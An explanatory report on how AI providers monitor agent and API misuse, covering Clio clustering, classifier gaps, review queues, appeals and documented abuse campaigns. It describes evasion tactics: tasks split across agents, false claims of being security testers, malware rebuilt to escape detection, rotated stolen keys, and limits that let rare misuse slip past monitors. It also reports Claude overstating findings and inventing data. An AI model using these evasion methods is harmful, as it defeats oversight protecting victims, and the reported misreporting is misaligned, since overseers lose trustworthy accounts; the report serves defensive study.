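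In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't normally ban an account for one violation of that kind, but it removed these because they were acting together. Investigators also used Clio to find several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

Because Clio compares meanings, it can group prompts that share few exact words. Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these campaigns would have evaded simpler text matching. They don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent or how many campaigns Clio missed, so the cases don't establish Clio's precision or recall.

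Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what misuse to expect. After launching computer use, the company ran Clio on a large sample of conversations involving the feature. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic screened for political conversations and clustered them. Most of the clusters that Tamkin and colleagues mention were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff investigated others with further Clio runs and limited manual review. The election-related activity that staff removed was mostly ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy prohibited. The searches were open-ended, but the published findings on the elections are mainly violations that the policy already covered.

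### Checking what classifiers flag and miss

Clio can also reveal systematic mistakes in a provider's classifiers. Suppose 800 people ask for help with their résumés and a classifier flags 40 of the conversations. A reviewer who reads those flags among thousands of others may treat each as an isolated error. If Clio puts all 800 conversations in one cluster, the reviewer can see that the classifier flagged 5% of them.

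Tamkin and colleagues grouped a sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations into clusters. For each cluster, they compared the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged with the average concern score given by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high flag rate with a low concern score suggests false alarms, while the reverse suggests missed violations.

The classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, probably because résumés contain so much personal information. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster about "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes.

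The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, so each accounts for about half the variation in the other. Where they disagree, the concern score may be wrong, because its rank correlation with human ratings on 200 conversations was good but imperfect, at 0.84. The comparison also can't reveal harmful conversations that both the classifiers and Claude miss, which is likely to happen with decomposition.

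### Research use and safety use

The privacy protections described above apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says that only a small number of authorized staff can see the results.

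A safety investigator might find a cluster called "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails", then identify and review the accounts behind it. Authorized staff can open the original conversations in a secure environment. When Anthropic published the system in 2024, it took no automated action based on clusters alone. Such action could wrongly penalize a journalist whose research into misleading emails was placed in the same cluster.

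When used for research, Clio gives Anthropic employees no access to the conversations. In the 2026 pilot, staff also read every cluster description before sharing any with outside researchers. They removed or edited a few, including some that explained how users had got around safeguards.

Research results can still lead to an investigation. When they reveal policy violations, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The data doesn't identify the accounts involved, so the team would need another method, such as a safety run, to find them.

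### Why rare misuse doesn't appear

Clio is poorly suited to finding one person who does something extremely harmful, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is its minimum cluster size, which protects anyone whose conversations are unlike other people's, including an unusual abuser.

Turning off the minimum, as Anthropic does in safety investigations, solves only part of the problem. In the invented batch, the three hospital conversations disappeared because k-means put them in a cluster of 150 conversations about computer networks. The model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 150 summaries, so it has about a 71% chance of reading at least one about the hospital. Even then, it is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two.

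Increasing k produces smaller clusters, so a small pattern is more likely to get its own cluster, but analysts have more clusters to read. Anthropic doesn't publish its values of k because an abuser could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Random sampling also hides small campaigns. If Clio analyzes 1% of conversations, the sample will include about four from a campaign of 400, and there is a 97% chance that it will include none from a person who had three harmful conversations. A campaign would need about 5,000 conversations to reach a minimum of 50 in the sample.

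Analysts are more likely to find a few cases of misuse if they first select conversations on one subject. Among conversations about hospital networks, for example, three break-in attempts may be easy to notice. But analysts then have to know what to look for, which gives up much of the advantage of an open-ended search. Finding no suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that no misuse occurred.

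### API traffic and long agent sessions

Anthropic runs Clio on only part of its API traffic. In 2024 it used a subset of traffic from its own API for safety investigations, excluding some accounts, such as trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements. The usage figures it published that year came from consumer conversations, and the 2026 pilot also excluded API customers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes API traffic and covers 998,481 tool calls. Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and the system then grouped similar actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The study left out clusters with too few tool calls or customers.

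One of the riskiest clusters, with an average risk of 6.0, involved building software that looked ordinary but contained hidden ways to steal API keys. Anthropic believes many of these actions were tests of the model rather than real thefts, but couldn't tell for certain.

The study examined tool calls individually because Anthropic could not reliably group a customer's API requests into sessions. This method allows comparisons between very different agents, but it discards the order of their actions. For example, the analysis might place each step of the database theft described earlier in a different cluster, among thousands of ordinary development tasks.

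Sampling individual calls also gives long sessions more weight. An agent that makes 500 calls appears in the sample about 50 times as often as one that makes 10. The results therefore describe what agents spend their actions on, which may differ from what most customers use agents for.

Anthropic can study complete sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can link the requests. It has analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, collected between October 2025 and April 2026. This shows that aggregate analysis can work on whole agent sessions, at least in a product the provider controls.

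Even when the model has the complete session, a two-sentence summary may leave out a violation. If an agent spends 190 steps building a website and ten copying its customer records to an outside server, the summary may mention only the website. In the 2024 checks, the main errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones, but this helps only if the model identifies them as harmful.

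Clio also puts each conversation in just one cluster. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic. A provider could summarize each part of an agent's hours-long session and cluster those summaries, but it would then have to reconnect the parts to see what they accomplished together.

### Similar systems at other companies

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have also built systems for analyzing conversations in aggregate. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) compares their designs. Microsoft's system for studying health conversations is the most similar to Clio. It removes personal details, then has language models summarize the conversations, group them and name the groups.

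OpenAI's system removes personal details and then applies five classifiers, each with a fixed set of up to 333 labels. It publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Google's ATLAS, which studies how people use Gemini in the economy, also removes personal details. It then summarizes the parts of each conversation that help categorize it.

Fixed labels reveal less about individuals than free-form descriptions and make months easier to compare. They are less useful for discovering new kinds of misuse, because a conversation that fits no label well may end up under "other" or in the nearest ordinary category. The studies that Annamalai and colleagues cite cover general usage, so they don't establish whether these companies use the same systems to find abuse.

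### Planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues also showed that an outsider could make Clio reveal private information. In their attack, the outsider already knows a few facts about someone and plants conversations that resemble that person's. If Clio puts the planted conversations in the same cluster as the person's own, text in the planted ones can cause the cluster's description to include something the person told Claude.

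The researchers tested this attack on their own copy of Clio, mixing invented medical conversations with 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. With Claude models, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom identified their disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the same facts. A more cautious version of the attack answered in 17% of cases but was always right. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, which Anthropic hadn't designed the prompts for.

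The attack became less effective as the dataset grew. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the cautious version extracted the disease in 2% of cases, again without error.

In one set of tests, the attacker confidently extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions. The automated auditor accepted all of them and gave more than half the highest privacy score. Its explanations cited the absence of names and locations. This is a serious weakness in the final safeguard, so the clean audit in 2024 is limited evidence of privacy.

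When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to Clio. For the 2026 pilot, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the finished clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They couldn't identify any users, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic did not hire attackers to plant conversations for the pilot.

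Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because it announces the sampling period only after a study, and because the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling, automated checks and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance. They also point out that abusive networks already send Claude millions of requests.

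Random sampling makes the attack much harder than the laboratory results suggest. If a study samples 1% of conversations, the target's conversation has only a 1% chance of being included, whatever the attacker does. The attacker would also have to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, the overall chance of success would be about one in 5,000. However, an attacker who didn't care whose information they got could try many targets.

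Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This would force an attacker to use more accounts but would also remove more small patterns from the research results.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, so nobody can prove how much they reveal. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. Formally, a randomized method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set of results E,

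Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including one person's conversation can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 5, the limit is about 148 times.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a system similar to Clio that guarantees differential privacy. The system adds random noise when it chooses cluster centers and counts the conversations in each cluster. A language model then picks up to five words from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the word counts. The model that describes the cluster receives only the most frequent words, so it can't repeat a detail from anyone's conversation.

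URANIA's formal privacy guarantee causes it to lose a lot of information. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a version of Clio without formal privacy also appeared in URANIA's results. Each total for ε below is the sum of the ε values used in the individual steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
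| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high setting. The researchers suspect that the noisy clustering drops some kinds of conversation entirely. Better algorithms might reduce the loss, but it is likely to be greatest for less common topics, and new forms of abuse are usually uncommon at first.

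URANIA weakened the attack by Annamalai and colleagues. With Claude models and an ε of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, down from 100% against Clio. With an ε of 50, they were right 65% of the time. Both ε values are too high to give a meaningful guarantee in practice, and Kairouz is an author of both papers, so an independent test at stricter settings would be useful.

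The definition also limits what a private analysis can reveal about a lone abuser. If analysts accept a 1% chance that the results report a certain kind of misuse when none occurred, then with an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, one harmful conversation can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, whatever the algorithm. Having n such conversations can raise it by a factor of up to e^(n × ε), so with five or more the guarantee no longer rules out reliable detection. URANIA's guarantee covers single conversations rather than all of a person's activity, so someone who uses a chatbot every day gets much weaker protection than someone who uses it once.

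## Human review of flagged accounts

A suspicious cluster, a high account score or a worrying usage report only gives a provider a reason to investigate a customer. The provider still has to decide whether the customer broke the rules and what to do about it. Microsoft gives much of this work to a language model and sends people the cases the model can't settle. Anthropic staff have worked from reports written by a model.

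### Ranking the queue

Reviewers can't simply take flags in the order they arrive, because some cases are far more urgent than others. Microsoft's abuse score reflects how a pattern of use is developing and how urgent it seems, as well as how severe it is. Anthropic uses the harm tiers in its usage reports. Neither company publishes an exact formula, but a simple one would be:

priority = probability of a violation × harm that a decision now could prevent

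Suppose a spam account is 90% likely to be in violation and banning it today would prevent 10 units of harm. Its priority is the product of the two, 9. A possible ongoing break-in might be only 15% likely to be real, but stopping it would prevent 500 units of harm, so its priority is 75. A break-in that ended last week might be 95% likely to be real, but only 20 units of harm are left to prevent, so its priority is 19. Ranking by confidence alone would put the ongoing break-in last.

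If urgent cases keep arriving, reviewers may never reach the bottom of the queue. A provider can raise a case's priority the longer it waits, or set aside part of each day for low-ranked cases. Reviewing low-ranked cases also helps the provider check whether the ranking is accurate.

### Review at Microsoft

According to Microsoft's description of abuse monitoring for the models it sells on Azure, updated in October 2025, the company doesn't store prompts or responses for review by an AI model. An authorized employee may take over if the reviewing model's confidence is too low in a complex case, or if automated review isn't available.

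The employee uses a secure workstation and needs a team manager's approval for access. They look up individual requests by ID instead of browsing the customer's traffic, and they can open only data that the system has flagged or connected to a possible pattern of abuse. If the customer's deployment is in the European Economic Area, the employee must also be there. They then follow Microsoft's written guidelines to confirm or correct the system's finding.

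These limits protect customers' privacy, but they make the reviewer dependent on the monitors. A request from late in an agent session may contain most of the session's history, so the reviewer may need only one ID to see what happened. But when the customer's software starts a new conversation for every step, the reviewer can see the whole task only if the system has already linked those conversations.

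Microsoft exempts some customers from human review. To apply, customers need to have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program, and some advanced models have stricter criteria. Microsoft doesn't store exempt customers' prompts for review, and no employee reads them. Automated review may continue as requests come in, though, and signs of severe or repeated abuse can lead Microsoft to limit a customer's access without any employee having read the traffic. Microsoft may then ask the customer to accept human review to reduce the risk of further limits.

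### Review at Anthropic

Sumers and colleagues describe how Anthropic's reviewers followed up a worrying usage report for computer use. The reviewers read the exchanges cited in the report, then a random sample of the account's other exchanges.

The random sample matters because the model that wrote the report also picked the citations. If the report is wrong about the account, the cited exchanges will probably be ones that fit the mistake. Suppose a report describes most of an account's 400 exchanges as attacks on other companies' servers, and all eight cited exchanges look like attacks. The reviewer opens 20 more at random. If 80% of the account's exchanges are attacks, about 16 of the 20 should be. If only 5% are, the reviewer will find about one, and the chance of finding five or more is below 1%. The other 19 may also explain the suspicious ones, for example by showing that the customer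 is a security company working for a client.

A reviewer who reads a random sample of the account's traffic is much more likely to notice that a report is exaggerated than to find one hidden step. The sample can't help if the reviewer has already ended the review because the report looked harmless.

### From dismissal to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the review of flagged ChatGPT accounts. Trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, give it a lower priority or pass it on for a more detailed review. If they find an offense that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately and may also ban the person's other accounts.

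A provider has several options between dismissing a flag and banning an account. Anthropic can warn a customer or turn off computer use for an account that shows signs of misuse. AWS may email a customer to ask how it uses Bedrock, and may suspend access if nobody replies. A company that misses the email could therefore lose access even if it has done nothing wrong.

Providers can also restrict access before they finish the review. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company's temporary limits on suspicious cyber activity can apply during the review. This makes sense when an agent could do serious damage in an hour, but any delay in the review keeps honest customers restricted for longer.

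### Referral to the authorities

The law requires providers to report some material. OpenAI, for example, must report apparent child sexual abuse material. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the second half of 2025, up from 613 in the first half. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic described only matching uploads against known material for the first half but added classifiers to its description for the second.

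Threats of violence require more judgment, and a review can lead to a ban without a police referral. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it didn't find credible and imminent planning of violence, its vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). About eight months later, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Police said eight people were killed and about 25 injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

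The automated system and the reviewers identified a policy violation, but the account didn't meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral to police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so it can refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account today. Under the looser criteria, OpenAI will also send police more reports about people who would never hurt anyone, and the letter doesn't estimate how many.

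A ban also prevents the provider from seeing what the person does next, unless it finds their next account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

These decisions concerned a consumer chatbot. When an API account serves thousands of end users, the provider may have only a hashed identifier for the person involved, so it would need the customer's help to identify that person to the police.

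### How many reviewers it takes

The base-rate example in the first section compared two monitors on one million sessions, 100 of them abusive. Suppose those sessions are one day's traffic, each case takes 15 minutes to review, and a reviewer spends six hours a day on cases. Each reviewer can then handle 24 cases a day.

| | False-positive rate of 0.05% | False-positive rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
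| Flags per day | 594 | 100,084 |
| Review time | About 149 hours | About 25,000 hours |
| Reviewers needed each day | 25 | About 4,200 |
| Real violations each reviewer sees | Almost four a day | About one every 44 working days |

If flags arrive seven days a week and reviewers work five, the better monitor requires about 35 reviewers on staff, which is still realistic for a large company. The worse monitor requires over 5,800.

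Having a language model check the flags first reduces the reviewers' work. If it settles 90% of the better monitor's flags, about 59 cases a day remain, which is enough work for three reviewers. But if it also wrongly clears 10% of the flagged violations, the system's overall recall drops from 94% to about 85%, even if the reviewers make no mistakes on the remaining cases.

Microsoft's process has a similar weakness because a person reviews a case only when the model's confidence is low. If an intruder claims to be a hired tester, the model may wrongly classify the activity as legitimate with high confidence, and nobody will check the decision. A provider can look for such mistakes by having people review a random sample of the model's high-confidence decisions.

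### How a small shortage becomes a long delay

Little's law, a basic result about queues, connects a backlog to the time each case waits:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of cases waiting, λ is the average number that arrive per day, and W is the average wait in days. The law holds as long as the queue is reasonably stable.

The team of 25 can handle 600 cases a day, slightly more than the 594 that arrive. Suppose three reviewers are away for 30 days. The other 22 handle 528 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 66 a day and reaches 1,980. When the three return, the wait is

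W = 1,980 ÷ 594 ≈ 3.3 days

The full team can review only six more cases a day than arrive, so it needs 330 days to clear the backlog. One more reviewer would cut that to 66 days.

Reviewing urgent cases first makes the others wait longer. If reviewers handle the most urgent 10% immediately, the remaining cases wait about 3.7 days with the same backlog. Some of the customers waiting may already have lost access.

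Human review that happens several days later is too late to stop a fast data theft, but it can still help the provider warn the victim and find related accounts. For the fastest abuse, the provider has to rely on automatic blocking or a temporary restriction, followed by human review.

### What people can add

Human reviewers can use information that isn't in the API traffic. This is especially useful for abuse that takes many steps, because innocent and harmful sessions may look the same.

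Reviewers can use information from other investigations to assess a flagged account. Anthropic's Safeguards team compares its own data with industry reports and public code repositories, and monitors hacker forums. If an agent copies files to an unfamiliar server, the transcript may look like an ordinary backup, but a security company may have identified the server as part of a criminal operation a day earlier. An automated system could also check a list of known servers, but a person is more useful when the evidence is a vague forum post or a report about a group's usual methods.

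Human reviewers can also ask whether a customer had permission for the flagged activity. If an account is scanning a hospital's network, a reviewer could ask the customer for a contract and check that the customer's company exists. Contracts can be forged, so the reviewer might also want to contact the hospital, but that could expose confidential work or damage an honest security company's relationship with its client. For this reason, most providers probably ask the customer first.

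The customer's own staff may be better able to judge whether flagged activity is legitimate. A bank's security team, for example, knows whether it scheduled a test last night. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's reviewers receive the flags, and they may have clearance to read legal or drug-safety documents that outsiders can't see. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer can investigate an alert and choose to share content in an appeal. This lets an honest customer explain the flagged activity, although an abusive one can share only the exchanges that look innocent.

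### Where reviewers go wrong

The most obvious problem is the length of agent sessions. A 200-step session with 204,000 tokens of distinct text contains roughly 150,000 words, which would take about ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. In 15 minutes, a reviewer can read about 2.5% of it and has to trust a summary for the rest.

Trusting a summary is risky because it can influence how the reviewer interprets the original exchanges. Someone who has just read that an account is stealing passwords may see a routine login test as further proof. A provider could measure this effect by having some reviewers read the exchanges before the summary and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who read the summary first.

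Fatigue is also likely to be a problem, particularly with a poor monitor. A reviewer who sees one real violation every 44 working days will get used to dismissing flags.

Human review can't make up for a monitor that produces too many false alarms, because even fairly accurate reviewers will wrongly confirm many of them. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of real violations and 5% of harmless cases. If a monitor flags 94 real violations and 500 harmless cases, they confirm about 85 of the violations and 25 of the harmless cases, so about 23% of the accounts they confirm are innocent. If a worse monitor flags about 100,000 harmless cases, they wrongly confirm about 5,000 of them, and 98% of the confirmed accounts are innocent.

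A second review before any ban would reduce wrongful bans. In the example with the better monitor, it adds about 110 reviews a day, which takes five more people. If the second reviewers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, wrongful confirmations fall from 25 to about one, and real violations caught fall from 85 to 76. But if both reviewers read the same misleading summary, they will often make the same mistake.

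Measuring how often reviewers agree is one way to check their work, although the raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each confirm 16% of cases and agree on 80% of all cases. If they decided at random at those rates, they would still agree about 73% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

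Here κ is about 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Neither Microsoft's documentation nor the post by Sumers and colleagues gives an agreement rate for account reviews, so it's unclear how consistent these decisions are.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes the number of account bans and appeals on its transparency pages. The table uses the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions, and its percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

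| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In the second half of 2025, the bans Anthropic overturned equaled about 0.12% of all its bans. This figure may understate the share of bans that were wrong, because most banned users never appealed and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 47,000 would have been mistakes. The true number could be much lower, since someone who opened hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

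The figures also don't separate API customers from users of Claude.ai, or usage-policy violations from other reasons for a ban, such as using Claude in an unsupported region. So they are of little use for estimating how often Anthropic wrongly bans an API customer for misuse.

Online platforms in the European Union overturn a much larger share of contested decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that they reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own complaint systems. Many of these decisions concern individual posts, so they are only loosely comparable to account bans. A low rate of successful appeals could mean that a company makes few mistakes, or that it seldom acknowledges the ones it makes.

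Reports required by the same EU law contain little information about API enforcement. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and several related services but not the API, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of Claude.ai. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, which makes its suspension figures hard to interpret.

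In April 2026, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company, apparently because of a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo received only a vague message about a policy violation and could appeal only through a web form. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes the suspension to an automated enforcement system. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, but Belo's chief executive had complained publicly, so the case doesn't show how quickly a less visible customer would get an answer.

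A customer needs to know what it is accused of to appeal effectively. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" notify users of the details and reasons for a decision. Explaining every flag in full would help abusers learn what to avoid, but a provider could at least name the type of violation, the dates and the end user involved.

Deletion can also make an appeal harder, because Anthropic can keep flagged conversations longer than others. If a customer appeals after two months, the suspicious exchanges may still exist while the ordinary ones that would explain them are gone, and the customer's best evidence may be its own logs.

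Independent review has similar problems on other platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms don't supply the content it needs.

### Decisions as training labels

Reviewers' decisions can also help improve the monitors. Anthropic has used them to tune its usage reports, and its enforcement team has regularly audited the classifiers, according to *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated Anthropic page.

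Reviewers' mistakes can carry over into training. In the earlier example, about 23% of the confirmed cases were innocent, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to repeat some of the errors. Successful appeals can correct part of this if the provider also changes the original label.

A reviewer's label should include the reason for the decision. If a reviewer clears a security tester after seeing a contract, the session is harmless because of the contract, which doesn't appear in the traffic. Labeling the text itself as harmless would train the classifier not to flag an intruder who sends the same commands.

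Labels from flagged cases include no examples of abuse that every monitor missed, so retraining on them can reduce false alarms without helping the monitors catch that abuse. Reading some unflagged traffic could reveal some of it, but would intrude on users' privacy. Planted test cases only measure how well the monitors catch the kinds of abuse that the testers thought of.

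## How documented agentic abuse campaigns were detected

Providers' reports on real campaigns are useful for checking the methods described so far, but they usually describe the attacks at length and the detection in a sentence or two.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

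The attackers' software split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing credentials, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were doing defensive tests. Little in these exchanges would have triggered an exchange classifier, and a monitor limited to one session may have covered only one piece of the attack.

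Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The evidence must therefore have built up over many exchanges, and probably over many sessions, since the attackers carried work from one session to the next for days. Anthropic doesn't say which monitor flagged the activity, what threshold it crossed or how many accounts the group used.

The investigators found more evidence in the traffic as a whole. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is far too fast for a person. Claude also read much more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files instead of explaining things to someone. Neither sign would have distinguished the attackers from legitimate coding agents, which also work quickly and read more than they write.

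The campaign's own notes may have been better evidence. Claude kept files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that operators could resume the work or hand it over. Attackers who split a task among many agents still have to combine the results somewhere. If a model reads or writes the combined record, its contents pass through the API, and a monitor could see in one exchange what was hidden across the separate tasks. But hired security testers keep similar notes, and Anthropic doesn't say whether these files helped detect the campaign.

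The transcripts made it look as if the group had done more harm than it had, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work.

Anthropic gives no start date for the operation, so the time to detection is unknown. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a victim's database, so the attackers could have completed several more thefts in those ten days through any account that was still open. Banning an account also doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, and the attackers appear to have passed their access to other teams.

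Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers. It also began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early and developing new ways to investigate large distributed operations. These two efforts seem more relevant to this case, since even a better classifier of individual exchanges would still have received tasks that looked legitimate.

### Six later cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers campaigns the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic labels most of the groups behind them GTG, for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number. The table compares six of these cases with the 2025 campaign. "Not stated" means Anthropic doesn't give the information.

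| Case | Where the abuse became visible | What exposed it | How long it had run | Harm already done | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 (GTG-1002) | Many exchanges, probably many sessions | Sustained activity | Not stated | A handful of about 30 targets breached | Better cyber classifiers, prototypes for early detection |
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data | Safeguards, without details |
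| Data theft and extortion (GTG-50014) | Not stated | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key | More than a terabyte taken from one company | Measures to detect the same groups |
| Platform for virus researchers | One exchange, then several accounts | A blocked request | Not stated | Help with research that could be misused | Bans, action against relay networks |
| Fake dating profiles (GTG-15001) | Probably several accounts | Probably links to proxy networks | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people in conversations with AI personas | Bans, details shared with other companies |
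| Weapons cell in Yemen (GTG-87001) | Probably several sessions | An internal investigation | Not stated | One rocket test, apparently a failure | New weapons classifiers |
| Pro-Russian radio content (GTG-04001) | One account | A tip from outside investigators | Not stated | Daily broadcasts | Automated detection of similar behavior |

Some of these entries are inferences, because Anthropic seldom says which span of evidence led it to detect a campaign. It never reports the full time to detection for these cases, and the two durations cover only the parts of the campaigns that it chose to measure.

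### A blocked request that exposed a network

The biology case began in May 2026, when an exchange classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity, and it named a military research institute as the site of the work.

Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institution. It found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and hid its content by using a service with zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm.

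The bans had a limited effect. The operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. The operator also changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models, and one of the software's tests checked that requests Claude would normally refuse never reached it. This change removed the signal that had exposed the platform, because Anthropic's classifier can't flag requests sent to a competitor. Anthropic knows about the change because Claude wrote much of the code for it.

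The content of requests was less useful in two other biology cases, in which researchers used Claude to design toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The classifier targets known biological weapons, so it let most of this work through by design. Anthropic instead banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

GTG-50014 is a set of criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. During several intrusions, they stole the victims' keys for AI services. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain, which they breached.

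A sudden change in use is the main sign of a stolen key, but evidently nobody stopped the misuse of this one quickly. Perhaps the owner already used Claude for programming and the new traffic didn't stand out, or perhaps a monitor flagged it and nobody acted in time. Anthropic doesn't say whether its own systems, the key's owner or someone else discovered the theft.

A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, ran a separate campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's software switched among the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. This makes account records less useful for detection, because each account contains only part of the campaign, mixed with a legitimate company's requests.

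The extortion group also worked quickly. In one intrusion, it went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The 3.3-day review backlog in the earlier example is about 26 times as long, and a monitor that flagged the account at the end of its first day would also have been too late. Another affiliate copied login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

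### A detailed attack and an unexplained detection

Anthropic describes the Russian group, GTG-20006, in more detail than almost any other, but does not say how it noticed the group, when the activity began or when the bans took place. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole email from at least eight. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

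One part of the operation seems detectable in principle. The group's agents checked whether security products recognized its malware, then changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognized it. A single request to modify a program is weak evidence of abuse, but a monitor that reads a whole session or an account's history should be able to flag the full cycle as suspicious. Some security testers do similar work for clients, though. It is unknown whether the cycle contributed to the detection of this operation.

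### Deception outside the conversation

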